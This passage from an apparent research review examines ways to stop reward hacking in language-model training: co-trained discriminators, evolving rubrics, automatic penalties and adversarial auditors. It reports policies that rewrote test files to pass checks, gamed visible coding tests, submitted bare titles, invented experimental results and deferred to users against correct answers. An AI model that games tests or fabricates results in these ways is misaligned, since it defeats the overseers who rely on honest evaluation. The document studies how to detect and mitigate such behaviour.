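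Both experiments also still used the checker to evaluate models. Bou and colleagues tested each model regularly and reported its best held-out accuracy, and Cai and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best validation performance. Developers with no checker would need another way to decide when to stop training. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the models rewarded by the checker, to see whether extra time would close the gap.

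The judge's instructions gave it a further advantage. In the multiplication task, they described the references as exact products. In Countdown-Code, they included the rules for a valid solution and indicated whether the policy had changed the test file. A model that can do the arithmetic could use those instructions to check answers from the start. The judge still had to learn to apply the rules reliably, but it didn't have to learn from examples what made the references good. The chemistry instructions contained only the question and the proposed formula, so that task is a better test of whether the judge can learn this from examples.

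#### How strong the judge must be

The judge's size made a large difference. In multiplication, a 0.6B policy reached 86.1% accuracy with a judge its own size and 94.9% with a 4B judge. In Countdown-Code, a 1.7B policy reached an average reward of 71.8 with a judge its own size. With the smaller judges, the policy levelled off or got worse as training continued. With the 32B judge, it improved steadily and passed the checker's result by step 4,000.

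The declines with small judges occurred even though the judges were still learning. This fits the theoretical point that a limited discriminator leaves some qualities unprotected. Updating such a judge more often doesn't increase its capacity.

Chi and colleagues found no benefit from a larger discriminator. Increasing its size from 3B to 7B for a 3B student lowered the GPT-4o score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a similar change for a 7B student lowered it from 50.8 to 50.5. This may be because their method does nothing to hold back a discriminator that gets too far ahead, whereas Bou and colleagues pause theirs. The tasks and measures also differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

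Damani and colleagues were more pessimistic about correctness. When they used the discriminator as the only reward for fixing bugs, the policy learned to make small edits like those of human programmers but didn't become more accurate. It also didn't improve meaningfully on Countdown-Code. They argue that the references show the size of an edit directly but correctness only implicitly.

The Countdown-Code experiment used a discriminator the same size as the policy and trained for far fewer steps. One pass through its 15,000 examples, at 128 prompts per step, takes about 117 steps, while RAL's largest judge needed 4,000 to overtake the checker. Either difference could explain the gap. Together, the two studies suggest that a discriminator learns to recognize style early in training and learns to recognize correctness only later, if it does so at all.

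### Adding a discriminator to a flawed reward

Developers who already have a reward can add a discriminator to discourage the policy from hacking it. Damani and colleagues tested this in Countdown-Code with a checker that runs whatever test file the policy submits. Trained on this checker alone, the policy stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the tests. More than 96% of its answers were hacks, with or without a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues suggest the penalty failed because it compares outputs token by token, and a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

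When they multiplied the checker's reward by the discriminator's score, the hacking rate ended at about 1%. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a policy trained with tests it could not alter. Multiplying worked better than adding. If the discriminator scores an obvious hack at 0 and an honest answer at 0.5, adding the two rewards gives 1 to a hack that passes the tests and 0.5 to an honest failure, so the policy still benefits from hacking whenever it can't solve the problem. Multiplying them gives 0 to both and a positive reward only to an honest success.

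The hacking rate rose around step 30 and then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues think that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the policy's work. Supporters of updating predict this self-correction, and here a separate check could confirm that the policy had returned to honest solutions. The discriminator received the submitted test file, so the hack was visible in its input. A hack that left no trace there would not have triggered the same correction.

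With a final hacking rate of 1% and 10% of the references cheating, the best discriminator for the policy's current answers would score a hack at $0.10/(0.10+0.01)$, or about 0.91, and an honest answer at about 0.48, so it would encourage hacking. The replay of older outputs may have kept the discriminator's scores for hacks low after hacks became rare, or the run may have ended before hacking returned. A run of a few thousand steps would help distinguish these explanations.

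On bug fixing, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as with unit tests alone. The policy trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, but when the discriminator was added, the size of its edits closely matched that of human fixes. The discriminator made a real improvement in how the policy fixed bugs, while the tests protected correctness.

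Neither experiment included a frozen discriminator, so they show that a discriminator helped but not how much of the benefit came from updating it. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and updated discriminators on mathematical reasoning. The discriminator reads the policy's reasoning in slices of around 320 tokens and marks each as sound or unsound. The policy's reward is the share of sound slices plus one point for a correct final answer. The discriminator receives reward for telling the policy's slices from reference slices and for marks that match whether the final answer was correct.

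| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Final answer only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Final answer and frozen discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Final answer and co-trained discriminator | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Updating the discriminator added 2.7 points on the 2024 problems and 2.3 points on the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The frozen discriminator also did better than the final-answer reward, so there is no sign that the policy had hacked it within the 400 training steps. Updating somewhat improved a reward that already worked here, rather than fixing a broken one.

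Liu and colleagues warn that co-evolution can encourage reward hacking, because the discriminator may drift toward approving everything while the policy learns to write steps that look plausible but have little substance. Tying the discriminator's judgments to the correctness of final answers counteracts this drift. In the ablation, training with only the reference-matching reward reached 60.2% on AIME 2024, and adding the answer-based reward raised this to 61.3%.

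#### Musical accompaniment

Wu and colleagues trained a model to accompany melodies with chords, and it learned to satisfy a reward for harmony by repeating a few safe chords. They then added a discriminator to the reward. They measured harmony as the share of melody notes that belong to the chord played at the same moment, and diversity as the effective number of different chord patterns.

| System | Harmony | Diversity |
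|---|---|---|
| Trained only by imitation | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Rewarded without a discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Rewarded with a discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Over three runs, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. But the diversity score isn't fully independent of training, because it compares chords using part of one of the reward models.

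The 12 musicians provided a more independent test. They rated the new system significantly higher than an earlier one, ReaLchords, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords had also trained on less data and without a bonus for varied output. The musicians didn't play with the version of the new system that lacked only the discriminator, so their ratings can't isolate the discriminator's effect.

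Wu and colleagues also found a hack that the discriminator did not stop. Their full reward includes penalties for silence, stopping early, repeating a chord too often and producing invalid sequences. When they removed these penalties but kept the co-trained discriminator, the policy began to write chord sequences that broke the basic format, in which each chord must start before it can be held. The output was too degenerate for them to score its harmony or diversity meaningfully. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences largely fixed the problem.

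The real music followed the format, so a discriminator could have learned to reject these sequences. In the main run, the discriminator updated only 67 times during 1,000 policy updates, and only 27 times in the last 800. If it updated as rarely in the version without penalties, it may have been too slow to detect the hack. A simple fixed rule prevented the hack where the co-evolving reward had failed to.

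### Results measured as likeness

No program can check the quality of open-ended writing, so Damani and colleagues rewarded their story-writing model when a judge model preferred its story to a human one. Training with both this reward and a discriminator raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to the stronger outside judge. The judge's reward alone did marginally better, so the discriminator did not cause this gain. Without the discriminator, however, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator slightly reduced the judge's approval but brought the stories closer to human writing in tone, style and variety. Whether this made the stories better depends on how much readers value that variety.

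Cai and colleagues trained RARO on poems and had GPT-5 compare the results with the expert originals. Their 7B policy won 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-5 had no part in training, so the higher win rate reflects more than the policy learning to satisfy its own critic, but it still depends on one model's judgment of poetry.

#### The judge that rewarded oysters

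Bou and colleagues also asked a policy to write plausible research abstracts but did not specify a subject. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, and a co-trained judge led the policy to write almost entirely biomedical abstracts. The variety of its topics fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

Bou and colleagues compared a discriminator trained alongside the policy with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The reward from the frozen judge rose steadily throughout training, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The wording varied, so a check for repeated phrases could have missed the collapse. When the same Haiku model was instructed to classify the abstracts by subject, it marked most of them as not biomedical. Haiku could therefore detect the problem with direct instructions, but the scores it gave as the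 judge didn't reflect it.

The policy hacked the frozen reward, but the two judges differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

| | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| What it read | One real and one generated abstract | One abstract at a time |
| Reward | 0 or 1 | A probability |
| Told that the references were biomedical | Yes | No |
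| Trained on the references | No | Yes |

The last difference is probably the most important. The frozen judge saw one random reference at a time and learned nothing from it, whereas the co-trained judge learned from thousands. A fairer comparison would have used a judge trained on the references and the policy's early abstracts and then frozen, which is how Chi and colleagues built their frozen discriminator. The frozen judge had some advantages, since it could compare two abstracts side by side and knew the right subject. Its failure shows that a capable model with good instructions isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the co-trained judge succeeded because it kept changing.

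#### A sawtooth in the judge's accuracy

During training on abstracts, the policy's reward and the judge's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. When the policy began producing a feature that led the judge to misclassify its outputs, its reward rose and the judge's accuracy fell. The judge then learned to recognise the feature, and the reward dropped again. Bou and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum in which each round removes one difference between the policy's outputs and the references. The same curve could also come from the policy cycling through old features, as the robots did when they kept rediscovering old strategies.

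They examined this more closely in their largest experiment, where a 32B policy, trained with a 235B judge, wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from the title alone. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on older ones stayed high, so it was not forgetting earlier tricks. The older abstracts came only from the last 500 batches, so the test could miss a slower cycle in which the policy returned to a trick it had abandoned before then.

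Better evidence against pure cycling comes from five models that had no role in training. Each read a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong at most 4% of the time before training and about 35% of the time at the final checkpoint. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Their error rate rose and fell during training, so the measured gain depends partly on when training stops, but the overall rise is much too large for the policy to have simply returned to where it started.

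#### Abstracts that fooled scientists

Bou and colleagues gave the same test to people who held or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field.

| Writer of the abstract | Outside models fooled | Scientists fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| Policy after training | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

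The scientists could not reliably tell the trained policy's abstracts from real ones. The 95% confidence interval on their 55% runs from 46% to 64%, which includes chance. The interval barely excludes the untrained policy's 44%, which is itself uncertain, so the improvement is less certain for human readers than for models. The models could still identify most of the generated abstracts, so a study that relied only on people would have overestimated how closely the policy matched the references.

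A generated grant abstract can fool readers without being good. One, on treating kidney injury, fooled all five models and most of the scientists who read it. It reports preliminary mouse experiments in which a new treatment outperformed the most advanced drug candidate. The policy had received only a title, so it either invented these experiments or borrowed them from another project. Real abstracts often report preliminary findings, so a judge trained on them rewards the policy for including some, and nothing in the reward checks whether the experiments took place. This is the earlier problem of tone and truth in a realistic setting. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

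Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained a model to reason in the style of Google's Gemini. Human experts could identify the imitation 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards. This shows a close match in style, but not whether the reasoning was sound.

### Keeping the two models in balance

All these methods need extra measures to keep training stable, and each measure targets a particular failure.

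| Measure | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer, which mixes old outputs into the discriminator's training | The discriminator forgets old hacks, so they can return |
| Update gate, which pauses the discriminator when it is winning | Loss of gradient |
| Warm-up before the contest begins | One model starts too far ahead |
| Averaged discriminator weights | The reward changes abruptly |
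| Label smoothing, which trains toward 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0 | The discriminator becomes overconfident |
| Paired comparison with a tie option | Near balance, the discriminator can only guess |

**Replay.** When Cai and colleagues removed replay, accuracy on DeepMath with a 1.5B model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any single component. Their buffer keeps every past answer, much like a hall of fame. In the grant experiment, replayed outputs and their references made up a third of each judge batch. *TAD* keeps only the last four batches, which is enough to stop its discriminator from overfitting to one batch but too few to preserve examples of old strategies.

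**Gates.** In most of their experiments, Bou and colleagues skip the discriminator's update when its average recent accuracy is above 75%, but for no more than 50 steps in a row. The limit matters because the policy trains against a frozen reward during the pause. Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator lasted about 300 steps before the policy visibly hacked it, so 50 seems reasonably cautious, though a policy that learns faster could hack it sooner. Wu and colleagues set no such limit. They update the discriminator only when the policy's average discriminator reward, $-\log(1-D)$, exceeds 1. If all outputs scored the same, this would require $D$ to be above 0.63, which means the policy would already be fooling the discriminator before an update.

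Chi and colleagues warm up both the student and the discriminator, and they tested the effect of removing each warm-up with a 7B student. The full method scored 50.8 on the main chat prompts. Without the student's warm-up it scored 49.7, because the discriminator could easily separate the two models' replies from the start. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone. Damani and colleagues train only the discriminator for the first 20 steps. Wu and colleagues train both from the start, but update the discriminator only once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps.

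**Smoothing.** In the grant experiment, the policy's reward comes from a slowly moving average of the judge's weights. At each step the average keeps 99.5% of its old value, so it takes about 138 steps to absorb half of a lasting change. This dampens the sawtooth but also delays the penalty for a new hack. Label smoothing with targets of 0.9 and 0.1 keeps the best discriminator's scores within that range, so *TAD*'s reward, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, stays between about −2.2 and 2.2. It doesn't restore a lost signal, because two obviously fake outputs still both score about 0.1.

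When the policy is nearly as good as the expert, a critic that reads one answer at a time can hardly tell them apart, and its random guesses make the reward noisy. Cai and colleagues' critic compares two answers and earns partial credit for declaring a tie. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and judging answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

Researchers have tested few of the other measures separately, so it is hard to say which a new project would need. Damani and colleagues say they reduced instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

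These measures also make training logs harder to interpret. An update gate holds the discriminator's accuracy down by design, so moderate accuracy partly reflects the developers' threshold. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a study of imitation learning for the tabletop game Klask, used several stabilisers, including a rule for freezing the discriminator. The training figures looked healthy, but the policy played badly. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected at a perfect balance, and its accuracy was 55–60%.

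When the researchers tested the discriminator directly, its score rose as the player's peg got closer to the ball. Experts do stay near the ball, but expert play involves much more than that. The scores also varied so little that they gave the policy only a weak reward. The discriminator's accuracy was near chance because it had learned little about expert play, not because the policy had learned to play like an expert.

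## Experiments with reward models and penalties updated during training

A discriminator learns only to identify where an output came from. Other methods update a reward meant to measure quality, by adding preference labels, penalizing particular behaviors or revising the grading criteria. Some correct the reward between training runs and keep it fixed during each run, while others keep correcting it as the policy trains.

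### Retraining on fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the oldest approach, retraining the reward model on fresh labels and then training the policy again. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model supplied the labels and the gold score in place of people. It had seven billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models used to train the policy had 70 or 160 million. In each round the large model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

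In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance if the policy had restarted from the original model each round. How much the score improved depended on three design choices.

The choice of labels mattered most. Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the newest labels did worse, and training on a sample from every round, no larger than one round's labels, did only slightly better than that. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than including labels from earlier policies.

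The second choice was how to use the earlier reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With the smaller reward models, these combinations did about as well as the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the result from using all the labels.

The third choice was where the policy should restart each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new policies gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. Correcting the reward doesn't undo what a policy has already learned from the flawed version, so a method that corrects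 the reward during a single run has to catch hacks early.

Improvement slowed after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four. Gao and colleagues' formula, in which the benefit of $k$ rounds grows with $\log k$, also predicts shrinking gains. Part of the remaining overoptimisation was not visible in average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL divergences in every round. All of these results come from small models and a simulated labeller whose standards never changed, so results with human labels could be less clear-cut.

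#### When retraining settles down

Wolf and colleagues also asked whether repeated retraining should converge. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. A theorem from supervised learning guarantees convergence to a stable model under three conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data it later receives. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the reward can make a very different kind of answer the best one.

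In a simplified example, let $w$ be the weight that a reward model puts on length. The more the policy pads its answers, the more labellers prefer shorter ones. Suppose that using only the labels on a policy trained with weight $w$ would produce a new weight of $1-1.5w$, and that the policy starts afresh each round. The stable weight is 0.4, since $1-1.5\times0.4=0.4$. The first labels come from an untrained policy, for which $w=0$.

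| Round | Weight from newest labels only | Weight from all labels so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.63 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 3.44 | 0.40 |

With only the newest labels, each correction overshoots, so the reward model favours long answers, then short ones, then long ones again, more strongly each time. Averaging over all the labels brings the weight close to 0.4 within three rounds. Real training was less extreme, since Wolf and colleagues saw improvement even with the newest labels alone, but a correction can still replace an exploit with its opposite.

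### Penalties written during the run

In Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues deduct half a point from a frozen reward model's score for each listed habit that a judge model finds in an answer. The model that proposes penalties reads two answers to each of 16 prompts and is told which answers scored above their group's average. Training is about to reinforce those answers, so the model looks for faults in them. A proposal needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the same habit. The search for new penalties runs in the background while training continues.

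Baldo and colleagues retire a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it. This keeps the list of penalties short, but a habit can return once it is no longer penalized, much as abandoned strategies returned in the robot experiments. In story writing, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, retired, and added again at step 45.

On the counselling benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, the policy trained with Dynalize finished at 3.80, against 3.37 for the policy trained with the reward model alone. On the creative-writing benchmark, which runs from 0 to 100, it finished at 60.5 against 54.8. In both tasks, the policy with the higher benchmark score had the lower reward-model score. Dynalize reduced the decline late in training but didn't eliminate it. The counselling score fell by 0.12 from its peak of 3.92, compared with a fall of 0.32 without Dynalize, and the writing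 score fell by 1.6 from its peak of 62.1, compared with 4.1.

About half of the counselling gain came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rewards natural, non-formulaic wording. Most of the penalties target formulaic patterns. The score for clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and scored both benchmarks. Two other judge models rated the same counselling conversations and found advantages at least as large, but no other judges rated the stories. Agreement among judge models is also limited evidence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a policy that earned a high score from its gold judge even though 94% of its outputs began with the same line.

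In the counselling run, replies opening with "Okay" spread just as they had without Dynalize, until a penalty that named such openings took effect. New penalties kept appearing until step 187 of 200. At least five of the 20, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations that the patient hadn't asked for. Either the duplicate check let similar penalties through, or the policy kept finding slightly different ways to lecture, in which case each penalty partly shifted the exploit to a similar form.

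By the end of training, replies from the policy trained with Dynalize still triggered nearly two of the 20 penalties on average, compared with more than four for replies from the policy trained without it. The most common behaviors became rarer but never disappeared.

### Retraining the reward model on known hacks

Dynalize produces a list of hacks with examples of each, which a developer could use to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this with answers written during counselling training. As preferred examples, they chose answers that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They paired each one with an answer to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They then added these roughly 15,000 corrective pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

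A policy trained against the new model hacked it too. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as before.

The new reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. Held-out accuracy is the standard check on a reward model, but it gave no warning because it is measured on a fixed set of answers, not on the answers the policy produces after optimisation.

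Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found 15 hacks, which they describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. The two lists overlap more than that suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both, and at least five other entries closely match old ones, such as repeating the patient's words back before asking a question, so the retraining had not fully removed even the faults it targeted.

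Some of the new hacks are the opposite of earlier ones. Long-winded replies come up repeatedly as a fault in the first list, while the second includes one-word replies such as "Night." and brief, generic sign-offs. Training on the corrective pairs may have made the new reward model score short replies too highly, which would be the same kind of overshoot as in the length example above.

This is strong evidence that one targeted repair is not enough, but weaker evidence about repeated retraining with human labels. The corrective pairs came from a judge model's verdicts and the old reward model's scores rather than from human labels, so any bias missing from the list of penalties could have become stronger. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where an independent labeller judged new outputs in every round, retraining reduced overoptimisation.

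Baldo and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations would help, since a reward model that receives the policy's earlier replies could detect repetition. They let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient. Training on the reward model alone produced the same rise and fall, and several of the same habits.

### Training a hacker to find the flaws first

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for hacks before the main training run, because by the time a policy reveals a hack, it has already begun to learn it. The first stage freezes a reward model and trains two other models against each other. The Hacker is a language model rewarded for scoring highly on the reward model and for escaping detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's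 internal representation of an answer to estimate the probability $A$ that the answer is genuine.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. Beigi and colleagues rank them by

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the answer outscores the one people preferred, relative to the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's representation, the answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred one does. An answer that scores very well by moving in an unrelated direction has a high $S$ and becomes a training example of an exploit.

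In the second stage, they freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy on the reward $R\cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is the original reward and $A$ is the Auditor's rating. In one test where the reward model scored genuine answers and exploits almost equally, the Auditor rated genuine answers 0.89 on average and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

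The outside measures were how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, how often it gamed visible coding tests, and how often its code passed hidden tests. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent.

| Training | Gave in to the user | Gamed the tests | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Frozen reward model | 67.6 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
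| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Frozen reward model with Auditor | 36.4 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's answers removed a large part of the hacking, and the Auditor removed more. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to continuous correction throughout training. But the Auditor's weights don't change in the second stage, so neither it nor the retrained reward model learned anything during the run. The comparison suggests that training a separate detector with access to the reward model's internals is a better use of the same examples than retraining the reward model. It doesn't test whether an Auditor that kept learning would do better.

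Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can be safely frozen because it has already been trained against an opponent trying to evade it. The coding results don't fully support this, since the policy still gamed almost a fifth of its tests. The protection also depended on which hacks the Auditor was trained on. In their transfer experiments, an Auditor trained on answers that flatter the user reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%.

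### Grading criteria that change with the policy

Many developers replace the reward model with a language model that grades answers against written criteria, often called a rubric. Updating the rubric takes much less compute than training a new reward model.

In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) change only the grader's prompt. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), adds a second language model that periodically reads the criteria, some recent answers and the grader's scores. It looks for faults in the grading, drafts changes to the prompt for each of those answers and merges them into a new version. The weights of the grader and the second model stay fixed.

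A policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to write essays, and GPT-4o compared the results. Training failed completely when a 72-billion-parameter grader used a fixed prompt based on experts' criteria. The policy learned to submit only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and often received 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeats with the same random seed failed in the same way. The same prompt worked reasonably well with a smaller, 32-billion-parameter grader.

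Policies trained with MPO also began to submit bare titles, as well as answers in Chinese and very short fragments, but in their case the second model detected the problem and revised the criteria, and the policies recovered. This is direct evidence that changing the reward during training can correct reward hacking within the same run.

It is harder to tell from the training curves whether the essays improved, because the revised criteria offered more points in total and the reward would have risen anyway. Most of the useful changes came in the first five to ten of the 40 revisions, after which the criteria stabilised. The second model may have fixed the important faults by then, or it may have run out of faults it could recognise.

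On other tasks, Kim and colleagues used measures that didn't rely on GPT-4o. Agreement with human verdicts on moral dilemmas was 68.6% with MPO and 63.8% with the initial prompt left fixed. In mathematics, where half the scores came from checking the final answer, the figures were 50.4% with MPO and 48.8% with the fixed prompt. The policy trained with MPO wrote summaries that overlapped more with human-written references, but a policy trained on a fixed prompt that GPT-4o had helped to write did better when GPT-4o was the judge.

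#### Training the model that writes the criteria

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the writer of the grading criteria alongside the policy. It attaches two small sets of trainable weights to one language model. One set answers medical questions, the other writes criteria for grading the answers, and both update at every step. The judge that applies the criteria, DeepSeek-V3.2, stays fixed, as do the reference criteria that come with the training questions.

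The criteria writer's reward has four equal parts: separating the policy's answers, covering different aspects of quality, resembling the reference criteria, and helping the policy revise an answer to score better on those criteria. The last two parts anchor the new criteria to the reference ones. Ding and colleagues also trained a version without this anchor, in which a revision only had to score better on the new criteria.

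The table shows results for the smaller, four-billion-parameter model. The first two columns give the share of available points earned on medical questions. The third gives the share of general instructions that the policy followed in full.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
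| Changing criteria without the anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Changing criteria with the anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

The version without an anchor improved only on HealthBench Hard, which comes from the same collection as the training questions. Ding and colleagues describe those gains as meaningful, but on the other two tests this version finished below its starting point, much like the policy trained on fixed criteria. Only the anchored version improved on all three tests. This supports the view that the anchor matters more than whether the criteria change during training.

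Ding and colleagues also trained a policy with the criteria writer frozen from the start. This policy did better than one trained on the fixed reference criteria but worse than one trained with the full method, so continuing to update the criteria writer helped. However, all these results come from single runs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to produce responses this judge rates highly would have scored well in both. Ding and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator built on the same model may amplify each other's biases.

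Related methods differ mainly in which parts they keep fixed. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate project despite its name, always includes a fixed set of base criteria in the policy's reward and adds evolving ones. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a model that writes criteria and receives a reward when a small frozen judge ranks pairs of answers correctly. The pairs come entirely from the policy's own output, with no human labels.

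### Repairing once or throughout a run

Two experiments compare a reward that developers refined before training with one that changed during training. In the first, Kim and colleagues used an essay-grading prompt that researchers had improved over more than 60 earlier training runs, fixing each hack as it appeared. They kept this prompt fixed and compared the resulting policy with one trained using MPO, which started from a basic prompt and revised it during a single run. Based on GPT-4o's judgments, the MPO policy's Elo rating was 61 points higher with the larger grader and 145 points higher with the smaller one, equivalent to winning about 59% and 70% of direct comparisons.

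The second experiment is a cleaner test because the fixed reward came from the evolving one. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a language model revise the whole reward system every five steps, including the criteria, how each is converted to a score, and how the scores are combined. The method rescores the same recent answers under each proposed change and adopts the best change only if it corrects the faulty scores without disturbing sound ones. After a complete run, Li and colleagues used the final reward system, unchanged, to train a new policy from the beginning.

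| Reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Final system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Only the criteria updated | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Whole system updated | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The scores are averages from three judge models that took no part in training. The fixed system kept two-thirds of the gain in writing but none in role-play, even though it contained every correction from the successful run. The new policy may have found flaws that the first had never exposed, or criteria suited to a well-trained policy may have given it too little to learn from early in training. Kim and colleagues found that later versions of their criteria scored the same essays lower, which fits the second explanation. These results favour correction throughout a run, but only the first explanation involves hacking.

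Updating the reward during training doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. Li and colleagues also measured how often answers matched hacking patterns that they had defined in advance and hidden from the model revising the reward. In the writing task, the rate was 7.7% before training. It rose to 11.0% and 10.1% under two rival methods that generate new criteria as the policy changes, and to 13.8% and 14.7% under two methods with fixed criteria. In role-play, the two rival methods each ended with a higher rate than either fixed-criteria method. EvoRS ended slightly below the starting rate in both tasks.

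New criteria may fail because of how the grader adds them up. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer containing invented statistics. A new criterion about evidence is one item among many, so the answer can still score well, whereas a direct deduction, the method Dynalize uses for its penalties, lowers the score substantially.

Some reward updates also take more work than others. Wolf and colleagues needed new labels and a fresh policy in every round, while Dynalize and EvoRS only need extra calls to language models. The interval between updates ranges from one step in EvoRubrics to the 50-step phases that *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes in a rival method called EvoLM. A longer interval gives the policy more time to learn a hack, but it also gives the developers more evidence for the repair.

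### What no one has noticed

None of these experiments shows that repairs eventually eliminate all exploits. The better methods corrected hacks quickly enough that quality kept rising or fell only slightly. It is unknown whether they could keep doing so if training ran ten times as long.

A penalty can only target behaviour that some person or model has noticed. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize cannot act on a hack until it shows in the policy's answers. The hack must also be common enough to appear in a small sample. Suppose the proposing model recognises every instance of a fault and the fault is equally likely in every answer. A fault that occurs in 5% of answers then has a 47% chance of appearing under at least two of the 16 prompts in any one check, and a fault that occurs in 1% has a 4% chance. A fault that occurs in 0.1% of answers has only about a 2% chance of meeting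 that two-prompt standard in any of the 40 checks of a 200-step run.

Proposing penalties from sampled outputs works for habits such as overusing "Okay", which do harm by becoming common. It works poorly against dangerous advice that a counselling policy gives to one patient in a thousand. More frequent sampling would help with rare faults, but not with faults that the proposing model mistakes for quality, such as confident, well-phrased falsehoods, which could go unpenalised even if they appeared in every sample.

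## Experiments with models that judge their own work

When a policy, or a copy of it, scores its own outputs, faults are more likely to go unnoticed because the judge tends to share the policy's mistakes. The method is still attractive because developers need no second model, reference answers or human labels, and a judge that shares the policy's weights changes at every training step without separate training.

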